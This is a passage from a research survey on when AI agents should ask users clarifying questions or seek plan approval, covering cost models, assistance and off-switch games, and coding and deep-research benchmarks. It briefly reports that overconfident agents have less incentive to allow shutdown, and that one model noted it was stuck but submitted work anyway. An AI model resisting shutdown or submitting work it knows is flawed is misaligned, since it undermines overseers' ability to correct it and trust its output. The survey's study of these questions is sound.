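The value of a fact can also depend on what else the agent knows. In a task about planning shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference to an agent that knew only the existing records, but it changed the best plan for an agent that knew all the other missing facts. An agent that considers one question at a time could therefore dismiss a question it should ask later. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their agent looks only one step ahead.

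### What an approval is worth

Approval needs a separate model because its value depends on whether the user notices a fault in a proposal. Suppose 20% of an agent's plans are flawed, an uncaught flaw wastes 60 minutes, and reviewing a plan takes 4 minutes. Assume for now that a rejected plan is easy to repair.

A reviewer who rejects 70% of flawed plans saves 0.2 × 0.7 × 60 = 8.4 minutes per plan, or 4.4 after subtracting the 4 minutes spent on review. A reviewer who rejects only 15% saves 1.8 minutes, for a net loss of 2.2. With these figures, a reviewer has to reject a third of flawed plans to break even.

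The same rates determine how much an approval raises the chance that a plan is sound. Suppose both reviewers approve 95% of sound plans. Out of 100 plans, the careful reviewer approves 76 sound ones and 6 flawed ones, so an approved plan has about a 93% chance of being sound, up from 80%. The careless reviewer approves the same 76 sound plans and 17 flawed ones, which raises the chance only to about 82%.

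Reviewers can also damage sound plans. Suppose both reviewers "correct" the 5% of sound plans they don't approve, and each correction introduces a flaw that wastes 60 minutes. This adds an average of 0.8 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.4 wasted minutes per plan. The careful reviewer still saves a net 2 minutes per plan, but the careless reviewer now loses 4.6. Out of 100 plans, the careless reviewer repairs 3 and spoils 4, leaving more flawed plans than if nobody had reviewed them.

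In general, let *f* be the share of plans that are flawed, *d* the share of those that the reviewer catches, *e* the share of sound plans that the reviewer spoils, and *k* the cost of a review. With *L* again the cost of a mistake, approval is worthwhile when

*f* × *d* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *f*) × *e* × *L*

Only experiments with people can show what *d* and *e* are, but the inequality shows that the case for routine review weakens as agents improve. If only 5% of plans were flawed, even the careful reviewer would spend 4 minutes to save 2.1, before counting any harmful edits. Review would still make sense where a flaw could waste a whole day.

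The same inequality applies to success criteria, where *d* may be low because the fault is usually an omission, as with the target of 10% more sign-ups.

Questions and approvals also reduce each other's value. In the sign-up example, a plan based on the more likely reading has a 30% chance of having the wrong goal, or 10% if the agent asks a question first. The table compares the average minutes lost, ignoring harmful edits and assuming in both columns that answers to questions are right 90% of the time.

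| What the agent does | User catches 70% of wrong guesses | User catches 15% of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses silently | 18 | 18 |
| States its assumption and starts | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| Asks a question | 9 | 9 |
| Shows a plan and waits | 9.4 | 19.3 |
| Asks, then shows a plan and waits | 8.8 | 12.1 |

For an attentive user, adding a plan review after the question saves only 0.2 minutes, and even that assumes that someone who answered the question wrongly is at least as likely as usual to catch the mistake in the plan. For an inattentive user, plan approval alone is worse than a silent guess. The question is less affected by inattention because the user only has to say what they want, not spot a fault. In reality, though, an inattentive user would probably give worse answers too.

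### The assistance-game argument

So far, the agent has counted the user's lost time as its own loss. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to build this into an agent's objective. It models a person and a robot playing a cooperative game, a type now called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what that is, but the robot starts with only a range of possibilities. The robot therefore does better by learning what the person wants, and the person does better by teaching it, even though neither has a separate goal of doing so.

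In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person slightly prefers paperclips, valuing each at 0.52 and each staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might conclude that they strongly prefer paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, they give up 0.04, but the robot can infer that their preference is nearly even and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person's best action therefore depends on what the robot will learn from it. Similarly, a user who knows that an agent may misread "improve" has reason to add a few words to the request.

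The robot has the same kind of reason to ask, but it also shares the burden of asking. Even with the right objective, it should therefore ask only if the expected improvement outweighs that burden, which is the ask-or-act rule again.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the argument to a robot that can act at once or let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot has an incentive to leave the decision to the person if it is uncertain what the person wants and the person is at least somewhat rational. Plan approval is similar, since it gives the user a chance to stop the agent before it starts work.

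The argument describes an ideal agent, and current language models may not behave like one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions when set to reason harder. The extra reasoning seemed to go into improving the answer rather than considering whether to ask.

### Users who err, tire or have not decided

Consulting a person is less useful if the person makes mistakes. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too certain of what a person wants, and knows that the person is irrational, has less incentive to let the person switch it off. Similarly, in the sign-up example, an agent that is 90% sure gains nothing from an answer that is right 90% of the time.

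This is reasonable if the agent's confidence is justified. An agent that is 95% sure but right only 70% of the time will expect to lose an average of 3 minutes by guessing, and will instead lose 18. It won't ask a question, because by its own calculation guessing is better. Overconfident agents have the greatest need to consult, but the assistance-game argument gives them little reason to.

Tired users find questions more burdensome and answer them less accurately. Suppose that by the fifth question of the afternoon, answering takes the equivalent of 6 minutes of the user's time, counting irritation, and the answer is right only 80% of the time. If the agent is 70% sure of its guess, the answer is worth (0.8 − 0.7) × 60 = 6 minutes, so asking gains nothing. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, which they describe as a simplification, so their agent would not account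 for the user's fatigue.

The problem is harder when the user doesn't yet know what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the person knows the goal from the start and that it doesn't change. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes the person knows the goal. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer "I don't know", but treat such answers as random noise and leave them out of their model.

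If an undecided user's answer matches what they will want later only 60% of the time, and the agent's own guess is right 70% of the time, the answer is worthless. Giving the user something to react to may help more. If two rough mock-ups of the sign-up page take 8 minutes to make and review, and make the user's answer right 90% of the time, they are worth 12 minutes and the agent should make them. Asking the user to approve success criteria in advance would help much less, because their standards might still change when they saw the page.

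## Tests with simulated users in coding and office tasks

Researchers can measure how much asking questions helps an agent by taking a task that agents can already solve, removing some information from it, and giving the full version to a simulated user. They then compare how the agent does on the full task, on the reduced task, and on the reduced task when it can ask the user questions. Coding and office tasks suit this design because a program can often check the result, which is harder for a research report.

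### One bug report in three conditions

Vijayvargiya and colleagues built Ambig-SWE in this way from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. In one report, a user complains that the `Header.fromstring` method fails when given bytes (raw data) instead of text.

In the full condition, the agent reads the whole report and the developers' discussion of it. In the reduced condition, it reads only a summary written by GPT-4o, which mentions that "a method" fails with bytes while a similar method accepts both bytes and text. The agent has to search the code to work out which method fails.

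In the interactive condition, the agent gets the same summary but can question a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o, who has the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method was failing and for an example of the input. The simulated user named the method but had no specific example.

In each condition, the researchers use the project's tests to check whether the agent has fixed the problem. If the agent succeeds with the full report, fails with the summary, and succeeds with the summary after asking a question, the answer probably made the difference. If it succeeds with the summary alone, it didn't need to ask. A single success or failure may be luck, so the researchers compare success rates over many reports.

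### Detecting the gap, asking and using the answer

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues told agents that details were missing and that they should ask, all six models tested fixed significantly more issues than with the summary alone. The largest relative improvement was 74%, roughly what a model would gain by going from fixing 20% of issues to fixing 35%.

None of the models did as well after asking questions as they did with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of their full-report scores, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61%. Sonnet 4 fixed about 42% of issues after asking questions, compared with 40% for its predecessor, but its percentage was lower because it did much better than its predecessor with the full report.

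The agents almost never asked questions unless they were instructed to. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents could tell when a question was necessary by mixing full reports with summaries and telling the agents to ask only if something was unclear. Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the summaries and asked unnecessary ones on 8% of the full reports. When the instructions stressed that success depended on having all the details, these figures fell to 18% and 3%. But with the same instructions, Llama 3.1 asked questions on 93% of the full reports, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. The test counted only questions in the agent's first three turns, so it would have missed questions from an agent that read the code for longer before asking.

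The models also asked different kinds of questions. Given a summary of a bug in a program component called InheritDocstrings, Llama asked about known workarounds, which the simulated user knew nothing about. Haiku asked what the program did wrong and where the code was. It got both answers, though it could have found the code by searching. The two Sonnet models generally explored the project first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 learned almost as much from an average of four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

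An agent also has to use the answers well. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku obtained nearly the same amount of information, but Sonnet fixed 39.6% of issues and Haiku 26.8%. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes searched again for files that the simulated user had already identified.

One way to improve detection of missing information is to assign it to a separate agent. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this on another underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a multi-agent system fixed 69.4% of issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. They report that this closed the gap with agents given full instructions. The system asked more on complex tasks than on simple ones. Some of the gain may have come from the extra agents' additional reasoning rather than their questions.

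*CONTRA* (2026) reports that the Ask-or-Assume method often missed necessary questions on a different coding benchmark, in tests that included newer models such as GPT-5.5. It proposes a method that first collects many possible questions and then filters out unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, this method gave the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones for all four models tested. These results come from the paper that proposes the new method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

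### Which missing facts matter

Pu and colleagues remove information from tasks and check whether agents can manage without it. Their test, LHAW, contains 285 of these altered tasks from three benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code), TheAgentCompany (work at a simulated software company), and MCP-Atlas (tasks that require choosing among many software tools). The missing information may concern the goal, a constraint such as a budget, an input such as which file to use, or the context, such as who "the team" is.

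Agents attempt each reduced task several times. Pu and colleagues call the gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed but the results vary, and benign if every attempt reaches the same successful result. Agents can reliably fill in a benign gap. They discard a reduced task if it has become a different but complete request. For example, removing the age limits from a request to find users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request to find all users.

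The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign gaps. Pu and colleagues chose this mix, so it doesn't show how common each kind is in real requests.

The table shows the percentage of its tasks that each of two models solved at least once in three attempts. The last column shows how often each model asked at least one question when it could.

| Benchmark | Model | Full task | Reduced task | Reduced task with questions | Attempts with a question |
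|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 29% | 35% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |

On MCP-Atlas, both models regained more than half of what they had lost. GPT-5.2's baseline of 100% is probably too high, because Pu and colleagues included only tasks that it had solved at least once. They used the same rule for SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.2 scored 88% on the full tasks. With a lower baseline, asking would have recovered an even larger share of the loss on MCP-Atlas.

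The recovery on TheAgentCompany is harder to judge because the 85 reduced tasks come from only 13 originals. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 did better than GPT-5.2 when the models couldn't ask questions, but when they could, it rarely asked any and scored 12 points lower.

Asking questions helped more when more information was missing. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 13 percentage points from asking when one piece of information was missing and 42 when two were. The gain also depended on the type of information. Without asking, Opus solved 41% of tasks with a missing input and 92% of tasks with missing context. Asking added 43 points for missing inputs and nothing for missing context. Judging from the scores, only about a dozen tasks lacked context, so this last result is less certain.

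Vague wording could mislead agents more than leaving a detail out. When a request mentioned "the file" without saying which one, agents often made a confident wrong guess, whereas removing the phrase entirely could make the gap easier to notice. A request to "improve" a sign-up page is similarly vague.

### Telling agents that questions are costly

Pu and colleagues also tested whether Sonnet 4.5 would ask less if it believed the user was busy. In one version, the instructions said that the user was sitting with the agent, waiting to answer questions. In another, they said that the user was a busy executive and that the agent should interrupt only if it would otherwise fail.

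In 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, the agent asked the waiting user 266 questions, which raised the average share of each task it completed by 25.6 percentage points. It asked the executive 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The first 124 questions gained about 0.13 points each, and the other 142 about 0.06 each. The agent seems to have dropped mostly less valuable questions, though these still helped. Whether the extra 8.9 points justify 142 more interruptions depends on how much they would disrupt a real executive, which this test doesn't measure because the simulated executive loses no time.

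The agent also distinguished between types of gaps, asking the waiting user about one question per attempt on tasks with outcome-critical gaps but asking the executive only 0.22 on tasks with benign gaps.

Pu and colleagues had a language model classify the problems with the agents' questions. The most common was poor question quality, usually because the agent asked several things at once. The classifier labeled question quality as a problem in 97% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, and labeled GPT-5.2 as asking too much in 38% of them. It labeled Gemini 3 Flash as asking too little in 31% of the attempts in which that model asked anything.

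Across all models, the classifier found that agents asked too little in 26% of attempts with questions, but in 48% of those that failed. This suggests that agents sometimes failed because they stopped asking too soon. However, harder tasks may have made agents more likely both to miss questions and to fail.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

An agent can't ask about a problem until it has some sign that the problem exists. *HIL-BENCH* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 software and database tasks designed around this difficulty. Each contains three to five gaps, most of which an agent is likely to notice only after it starts exploring. For example, one database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops", and the agent has to search the database and its documentation to find out that neither says how short a quick stop is.

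Four leading models solved 86–91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the missing information, but only 5–38% when they had to ask for it. On the software tasks, their scores fell from 64–88% to 2–12%.

The fall is steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 found 62% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 62% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in about 15% of attempts.

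Elfeki and colleagues tested how many gaps were visible at the start by letting Opus read the database requests and ask questions, but not look at the databases or documentation. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 63% when it could explore. A clarifying model that follows OpenAI's sample instructions for deep research has the same limitation. A coding agent in plan mode has an advantage because it can explore first, but it may still miss problems that appear only when it runs or changes something.

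The 11% isn't an estimate for ordinary requests, because the test involved one model and only database tasks, and Elfeki and colleagues deliberately chose gaps that were hard to see at the start. Losing access affected contradictions least, since they were often visible in the request itself. For example, one request asked about schools in northern California but named schools in the south.

An agent may know that information is missing without knowing how much. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MT-InfoSeek, a collection of problems, each with a known set of facts that determine the answer. In logic puzzles with two missing facts, models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. The models often stopped asking before they had enough information. They could solve the puzzles once they had all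 the facts they needed, so their reasoning was not the main obstacle.

With the same total number of questions, models were usually more likely to get enough information if they could read each answer before choosing the next question. Huang and colleagues illustrate why with a patient who has arm pain. If the pain is worst in the hand, the next question might be whether the fingers change colour in the cold, but pain in the forearm calls for a different question. In the logic puzzles, a poor first question usually did little harm if the second asked for a fact that mattered.

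This is an argument against sending users one long list of questions before the agent starts. But a real person might prefer the list to several interruptions, and puzzles with automatic answers can't measure that preference.

### Missing a gap or keeping quiet about it

When an agent fails to ask a clarifying question, it may not have noticed that information was missing, or it may have noticed and carried on anyway. Changing the agent's instructions might be enough to make it ask about gaps it has noticed, but won't necessarily help it notice more.

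Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether the questions were ambiguous, most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But when asked to answer the same questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

The gap between noticing ambiguity and asking about it may be smaller than these figures suggest, because many models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. A model that flagged 70% of ambiguous questions and 60% of clear ones, for example, would barely distinguish between them. The models were also told to answer, which may have discouraged them from asking. The test used single questions and older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models asked even fewer clarifying questions when given relevant Wikipedia passages. If the same happens with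 agents, gathering material before acting may make them less likely to ask.

Elfeki and colleagues found both kinds of failure in newer agents. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex usually proceeded on mistaken beliefs without detecting that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised a problem without resolving it. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

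Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried to make agents ask for clarification when they notice that a request is incomplete. If an agent shopping for a shirt has only one confidence score, it may report low confidence either because several shirts look equally suitable or because the user hasn't given a size. Matsnev therefore had agents rate how incomplete the request was separately from their confidence in the next action. If the incompleteness score reached 0.5 out of 1, the agent had to ask for clarification.

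He tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked some information. He measured how well the agents chose when to ask by their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if an agent asks about most incomplete requests and few complete ones. The separate rating raised F1 by about 0.28 on average over a standard agent that reported a single confidence score.

Under the rule, GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete shopping requests, and most of the requests it asked about were complete. The rule should have led models to ask about nearly all the gaps they noticed, so GPT-5.1 seems to have missed many gaps rather than noticed them and kept quiet. The shopping gaps were detectable, since another model, GLM-4.7, asked about 83% of the incomplete requests. GPT-5.1 did better on household tasks, where it asked about 48% of the incomplete requests and rarely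 asked unnecessarily.

GPT-5.1 may have scored low because it didn't notice the details missing from the shopping requests, or because it judged that they didn't matter. If a request for a leather jacket leaves out the colour, an agent could reasonably pick any jacket that matches the rest of the request.

Agents with the extra rating completed an average of 27.0% of tasks across all five benchmarks in the study, including three with no deliberate gaps, compared with 28.6% for the standard agents. Matsnev found that some agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and then gave little thought to the next action. Edwards and Schuster's separate agent for detecting gaps may avoid this problem, but it requires running more than one agent.

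### Whether the text of a plan changes what the agent does

Making a plan can help an agent notice gaps in a task. Pu and colleagues compared four ways of instructing GPT-5.2 on TheAgentCompany. Agents told to plan explicitly before acting asked the most questions and did comparatively well on tasks with outcome-critical gaps, but the simplest instructions produced the most successes overall.

A plan is useful to the user only if the agent follows it. Li, Ning and Kong (2026) tested this in *The Default Trap* with pairs of plans that differed only in which of two pieces of information the agent should look up first. For example, a plan might tell a customer-service agent to check one order before another. In shop tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna looked up one item in 91% of runs when the plan prioritized it and in 0.3% when the plan prioritized the other. Across two models and three types of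 task, switching the priority changed how often agents chose an item by about 60–99 percentage points.

Without any plan, Luna still chose the first item in 85% of the shop runs, so a plan that gave priority to that item changed little. This suggests that approving an agent's own plan may not alter its first steps much, while editing the plan can redirect them.

The agent's default may also be arbitrary. In another experiment with three models, Li and colleagues reversed the order of a customer's purchases or reservations in a list. This changed how often agents defaulted to a given item by 63–98 points, but they still followed an explicit priority almost every time. A user who approves "check this order first" may therefore be approving a choice the agent made because of how the list was sorted.

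Following the plans did not reliably improve the finished work. In 1,080 complete runs, success rates with a plan were between 19.4 percentage points lower and 8.3 points higher than without one. For the shop and airline tasks, none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from chance.

That isn't surprising, since the plans only changed the order of two useful lookups. But a user who deletes "remove the email confirmation step" from a plan for a sign-up page changes the result. The experiment also kept the plan in the agent's view and measured its response mainly through one early choice. It shows that an edit can strongly influence the next step, but an agent might still drift from the plan over several hours of work. No users wrote or approved the plans, so the experiment didn't test whether people make good edits.

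### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users have the full task description, answer immediately and never tire, so in tests that use them, asking a question adds almost no delay or burden and the answer is nearly always right. In the earlier sign-up example, these conditions would double the average time saved by asking, from 9 minutes to 18.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. It also had the names of the files the agent needed to change, which many people who report bugs wouldn't know. Sonnet 3.5 fixed 60% of the issues for which it obtained these names and 38% of the others. The two groups of issues may have differed in difficulty, but the comparison suggests that some of the benefit of asking came from information that many real users couldn't have supplied.

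The tests also differ in how the simulated user answers questions. In HiL-Bench, a language model compares each question with a list of registered gaps and returns either a prepared answer or the words "irrelevant question". In LHAW, the simulated user answers only questions about the information the researchers removed, and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgement. In Matsnev's test, any request for clarification on an incomplete task reveals the entire goal, so a vague question works as well as a precise one. A model's score can therefore depend on the simulated user's rules for answering.

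The simulated user in *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses simple rules to decide whether a question has identified the missing detail. A language model agreed with those decisions in 193 of 200 cases. This agreement makes the scoring more trustworthy, but real people might still misunderstand the question or give a different answer.

The gaps in Ambig-SWE's task descriptions are also artificial. GPT-4o's summaries often leave out code and error messages that real but incomplete bug reports tend to keep. This probably makes the gaps easier to notice and the answers to clarifying questions more valuable than usual.

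Even the "full" version of a task can omit requirements. An audit in *TestJack* (2026) identified 29 underspecified tasks among the 113 in the coding benchmark DeepSWE. Each task's instructions left out at least one requirement that the reference solution met but most otherwise successful models did not. In two tasks that the audit examined closely, the instructions had two sensible readings, and the reference solution followed one of them. A simulated user who had only those instructions couldn't tell an agent which reading was intended.

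Some tasks have the opposite problem, because an agent can solve them without the missing information. Huang and colleagues report that a model with 30 billion parameters correctly answered about 60–70% of cases in MediQ, a medical benchmark, from the incomplete information it started with. If such a model scored 75% after asking questions, the questions might have added only 5 to 15 points, and the final score alone would greatly overstate its ability to find information.

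Huang and colleagues run each of their structured problems with every possible hidden answer, so a model can't succeed by always guessing the most likely one. Elfeki and colleagues keep only tasks that models solve at most 5% of the time without asking questions. Such tasks test whether an agent can find and ask the necessary questions, but they don't measure how often ordinary work requires them. Pu and colleagues kept some tasks that agents could solve without asking, including 35 of the 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, so their test also detects when an agent asks for information it doesn't need.

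## Tests of clarification before deep research

To test whether clarification helps, researchers first have to decide what makes one research report better than another, because reports have no equivalent of the software tests that check a bug fix. Two reports on the same topic can both be accurate and well sourced, yet only one may be what the user wanted.

### Well-supported answers and wanted answers

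Suppose someone who lives in a draughty Victorian house asks, "How well do heat pumps work?" and the agent writes a report on modern, well-insulated homes. If 38 of its 40 sources support the claims they're cited for, its citation precision is 95%. But a rubric (a list of what a good answer should contain) based on what the user meant might have ten items, such as how much insulation an old house needs first. If the report covers three of them, its rubric coverage is 30%. Another report might cover nine of the ten items, while only 20 of its 40 sources support its claims, giving it 90% coverage and 50% precision.

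The first report's fault is harder to notice than a bad citation. A reader can find a bad citation by opening the source, but a reader new to heat pumps may not know that the age of the house matters.

Wen and colleagues give an example about tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding. An agent that was asked about inhaling it as a mist after tonsil surgery covered 83% of the rubric. When the question no longer mentioned the surgery, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs and covered 42%.

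### What researchers leave out

Wen and colleagues' test, UNDERSPEC-DR, began with real requests. Three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science used an open deep-research agent, DR Tulu, for two weeks. When a report disappointed them, they rewrote the question until they were satisfied with the result. In 176 of 203 such cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Of these 176 first questions, 45% lacked scope (such as a period, place or population), 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences (such as criteria or format), with some lacking more than one.

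These logs include only questions that went badly the first time, so they don't show how often a first attempt is good enough. The researchers also wrote their final questions after reading at least one report, and they may have learned some of the missing details from it. A clarifying question at the start could not have elicited those details.

To measure the damage, Wen and colleagues took detailed questions from three benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 mini remove the scope, replace technical terms with general words, remove the preferences, or do all of these at once. Two of the researchers checked the results. The team also applied the same method to the junior researchers' final questions and asked GPT-4o to tell the rewritten versions from the real first attempts. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, little better than chance.

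Three agents answered both the complete and the reduced questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored all the answers against the complete question. The table shows the average percentage score for complete questions, then for questions with all three kinds of detail removed.

| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79 → 29 | 48 → 31 | 46 → 26 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 61 → 22 | 52 → 38 | 39 → 21 |
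| Tongyi-DR | 84 → 33 | 44 → 21 | 43 → 26 |

Scores fell significantly in seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark when scope was removed from the questions, in seven when terminology was removed, and in only four when preferences were removed. However, few questions stated any preferences (27 of the 500 in ResearchQA), so the test could easily have missed a real effect of removing them.

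Citation precision did not change significantly when the question lacked detail. With all three kinds of detail missing, it went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Wen and colleagues could not measure it for Tongyi-DR, which doesn't cite its sources explicitly. DR Tulu's citations were poor even when the question was complete. Checking the sources would therefore not have warned a user that the question was too vague.

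The agents' searches suggest how this happens. When details were missing, the agents took fewer of their search terms from the user's question. More of the terms appeared in neither the question nor anything the agents had read, and presumably came from the model's own knowledge. The agents also switched between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less.

Some omissions did no harm. Leaving "moderate-to-severe" out of a question about treating eczema with methotrexate made no difference because DR Tulu discussed severe cases anyway. But replacing the name of a species with "a fungus" cut another answer's score from 75% to 25%. A clarifying question would have been worth asking only in the second case.

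### Ask, Assume and Unaware

Wen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to sort the agents' responses into three groups. In "Ask", the agent asked the user a question instead of answering. In "Assume", it recognised that something was missing, stated an assumption and went on. In "Unaware", it showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The model's labels closely matched the researchers' own on the roughly 190 responses they labelled themselves.

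The table gives the range across the three benchmarks for questions with all three kinds of detail missing.

| Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

Only GPT-5.4 asked for clarification with any regularity, mostly when a question left out a lot. When only the scope or only the preferences were missing, it asked at most 2% of the time.

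Runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than unaware runs in three of the four conditions. The agents themselves determined which runs fell into which group, so this difference doesn't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that an agent may be more likely to notice a gap when it is serious.

A made-up example shows how this could produce the result. Suppose 100 questions have mild gaps that lower the score by 10 points each, and another 100 have serious gaps that lower it by 40, whatever the agent does. The agent states an assumption for 10 of the mild gaps and 60 of the serious ones. Its "Assume" runs then lose an average of 36 points and its "Unaware" runs 19, even though stating the assumption had no effect. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give an agent the same questions twice and tell it to state its assumptions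 in only one of the two runs.

Stating an assumption can help the user see what went wrong even if it doesn't improve the report, but a rubric score doesn't reflect that benefit.

UNDERSPEC-DR measures how much missing information lowers agents' performance, but not how much of that loss clarifying questions would recover, because nobody answered the questions the agents asked. If the judge scored those questions as finished answers, the results also overstate GPT-5.4's losses.

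### How much a report gains from answers

In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to question a simulated user for nine turns. A larger model then combined the answers into a detailed request, and an existing research agent wrote the report.

For training, Luo and colleagues started with 50 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. A language model shortened each request and recorded the removed details as things the user wanted. It also added requirements from the marking rubric that depend on the user's preferences. Another model arranged possible questions so that each answer led to the next question. In a task about several firms' work on AI, for example, the user first chooses between the firms' outside activities and their internal strategy. A user who picks internal strategy then chooses between the firms' plans for AI and their training of staff. By following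 different answers, they turned the 50 tasks into 2,347 turns of practice dialogue.

The reward for each question was

2 × (similarity to the closest thing the user wants at that point) + (format score)

A separate model calculates the similarity score from the meaning of the two texts. The format score is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two at once and 0 for three or more. A single question with a similarity of 0.8 therefore scores 2.6.

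In a second stage, the training data also included conversations with a simulated user, and repetitive or irrelevant questions received penalties instead of the similarity reward. The first repeated question would score −3 and the second −7. Without this stage, the model's questions were just as good in scripted dialogues, but in live dialogues the share of questions that matched something the user wanted fell from 36% to 23%.

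The training reward depends only on the questions, so the reports are a separate test of whether the training worked. The table compares reports written without clarification, with the Qwen or OpenAI clarifying step, and with IntentRL. PDR-Bench pairs tasks with profiles of real people and scores how well a report suits that person.

| Research agent | Benchmark | No questions | Qwen or OpenAI step | IntentRL |
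|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | DeepResearch Bench | 39.4 | 40.7 | 43.7 |
| OpenAI | DeepResearch Bench | 36.6 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Gemini | DeepResearch Bench | 39.4 | not tested | 45.3 |
| Tavily | DeepResearch Bench | 39.4 | not tested | 42.1 |
| Qwen | PDR-Bench | 5.7 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| OpenAI | PDR-Bench | 5.3 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini | PDR-Bench | 6.5 | not tested | 7.1 |
| Tavily | PDR-Bench | 6.6 | not tested | 7.2 |

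IntentRL improved every agent's reports on both benchmarks. Qwen's reports fit the person less well with its own clarification step than with no questions, and Luo and colleagues don't explain why. The "OpenAI step" was GPT-4.1 following OpenAI's sample instructions for developers, so the comparison may not apply to the questions ChatGPT asks.

IntentRL's questions uncovered about 27% of what the simulated user wanted, compared with 7% for OpenAI's clarification step and 6% for Qwen's. The paper swaps its definitions of precision and recall at one point, and these figures use the definitions that fit its later analysis. Part of the advantage came from asking questions over more turns, but IntentRL uncovered 14% with only three. Reports improved up to nine turns and were worse at twelve, though a real user might stop answering long before the ninth.

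The gains on DeepResearch Bench are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use. The simulated user's wishes come partly from the rubrics that later score the report, so a good question can reveal some of the scoring criteria. The requests were also artificially short. When Luo and colleagues used the original, detailed requests, asking questions raised the overall score by only 1.6 points, from 45.2 to 46.8. PDR-Bench avoids both problems because its tasks come with user profiles and the researchers left the requests unchanged. IntentRL's gains there were smaller, at 0.4 to 0.8 points, but PDR-Bench uses a different scale.

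### Better on average, worse in one case in five

*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models on 100 shortened DeepResearch Bench requests. Each model ran the same research program with and without the chance to ask a simulated user questions. When questions were allowed, the model could ask once while planning, three times during the research and once before writing. The simulated user had a finished report that reflected one set of preferences, and the score measured how closely the model's report matched that one in content and coverage.

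Being able to ask questions raised the average score by 6.39 points. Llama 4 Maverick, which scored lowest without questions, gained the most (from 54.8 to 65.8), while GPT-5.1, which scored highest, gained the least (from 75.6 to 79.0). In Luo and colleagues' results on DeepResearch Bench, OpenAI's agent also had the lowest score without questions and gained the most, so those results don't clearly support their claim that stronger research agents benefit more.

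The report improved in 74.4% of 700 comparisons and got worse in 19.9%. Feng and colleagues take the second figure as evidence that agents sometimes ask the wrong thing or misuse the answer. That may be true, but two runs of the same agent can also differ by chance. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how many of the 139 declines were caused by a question.

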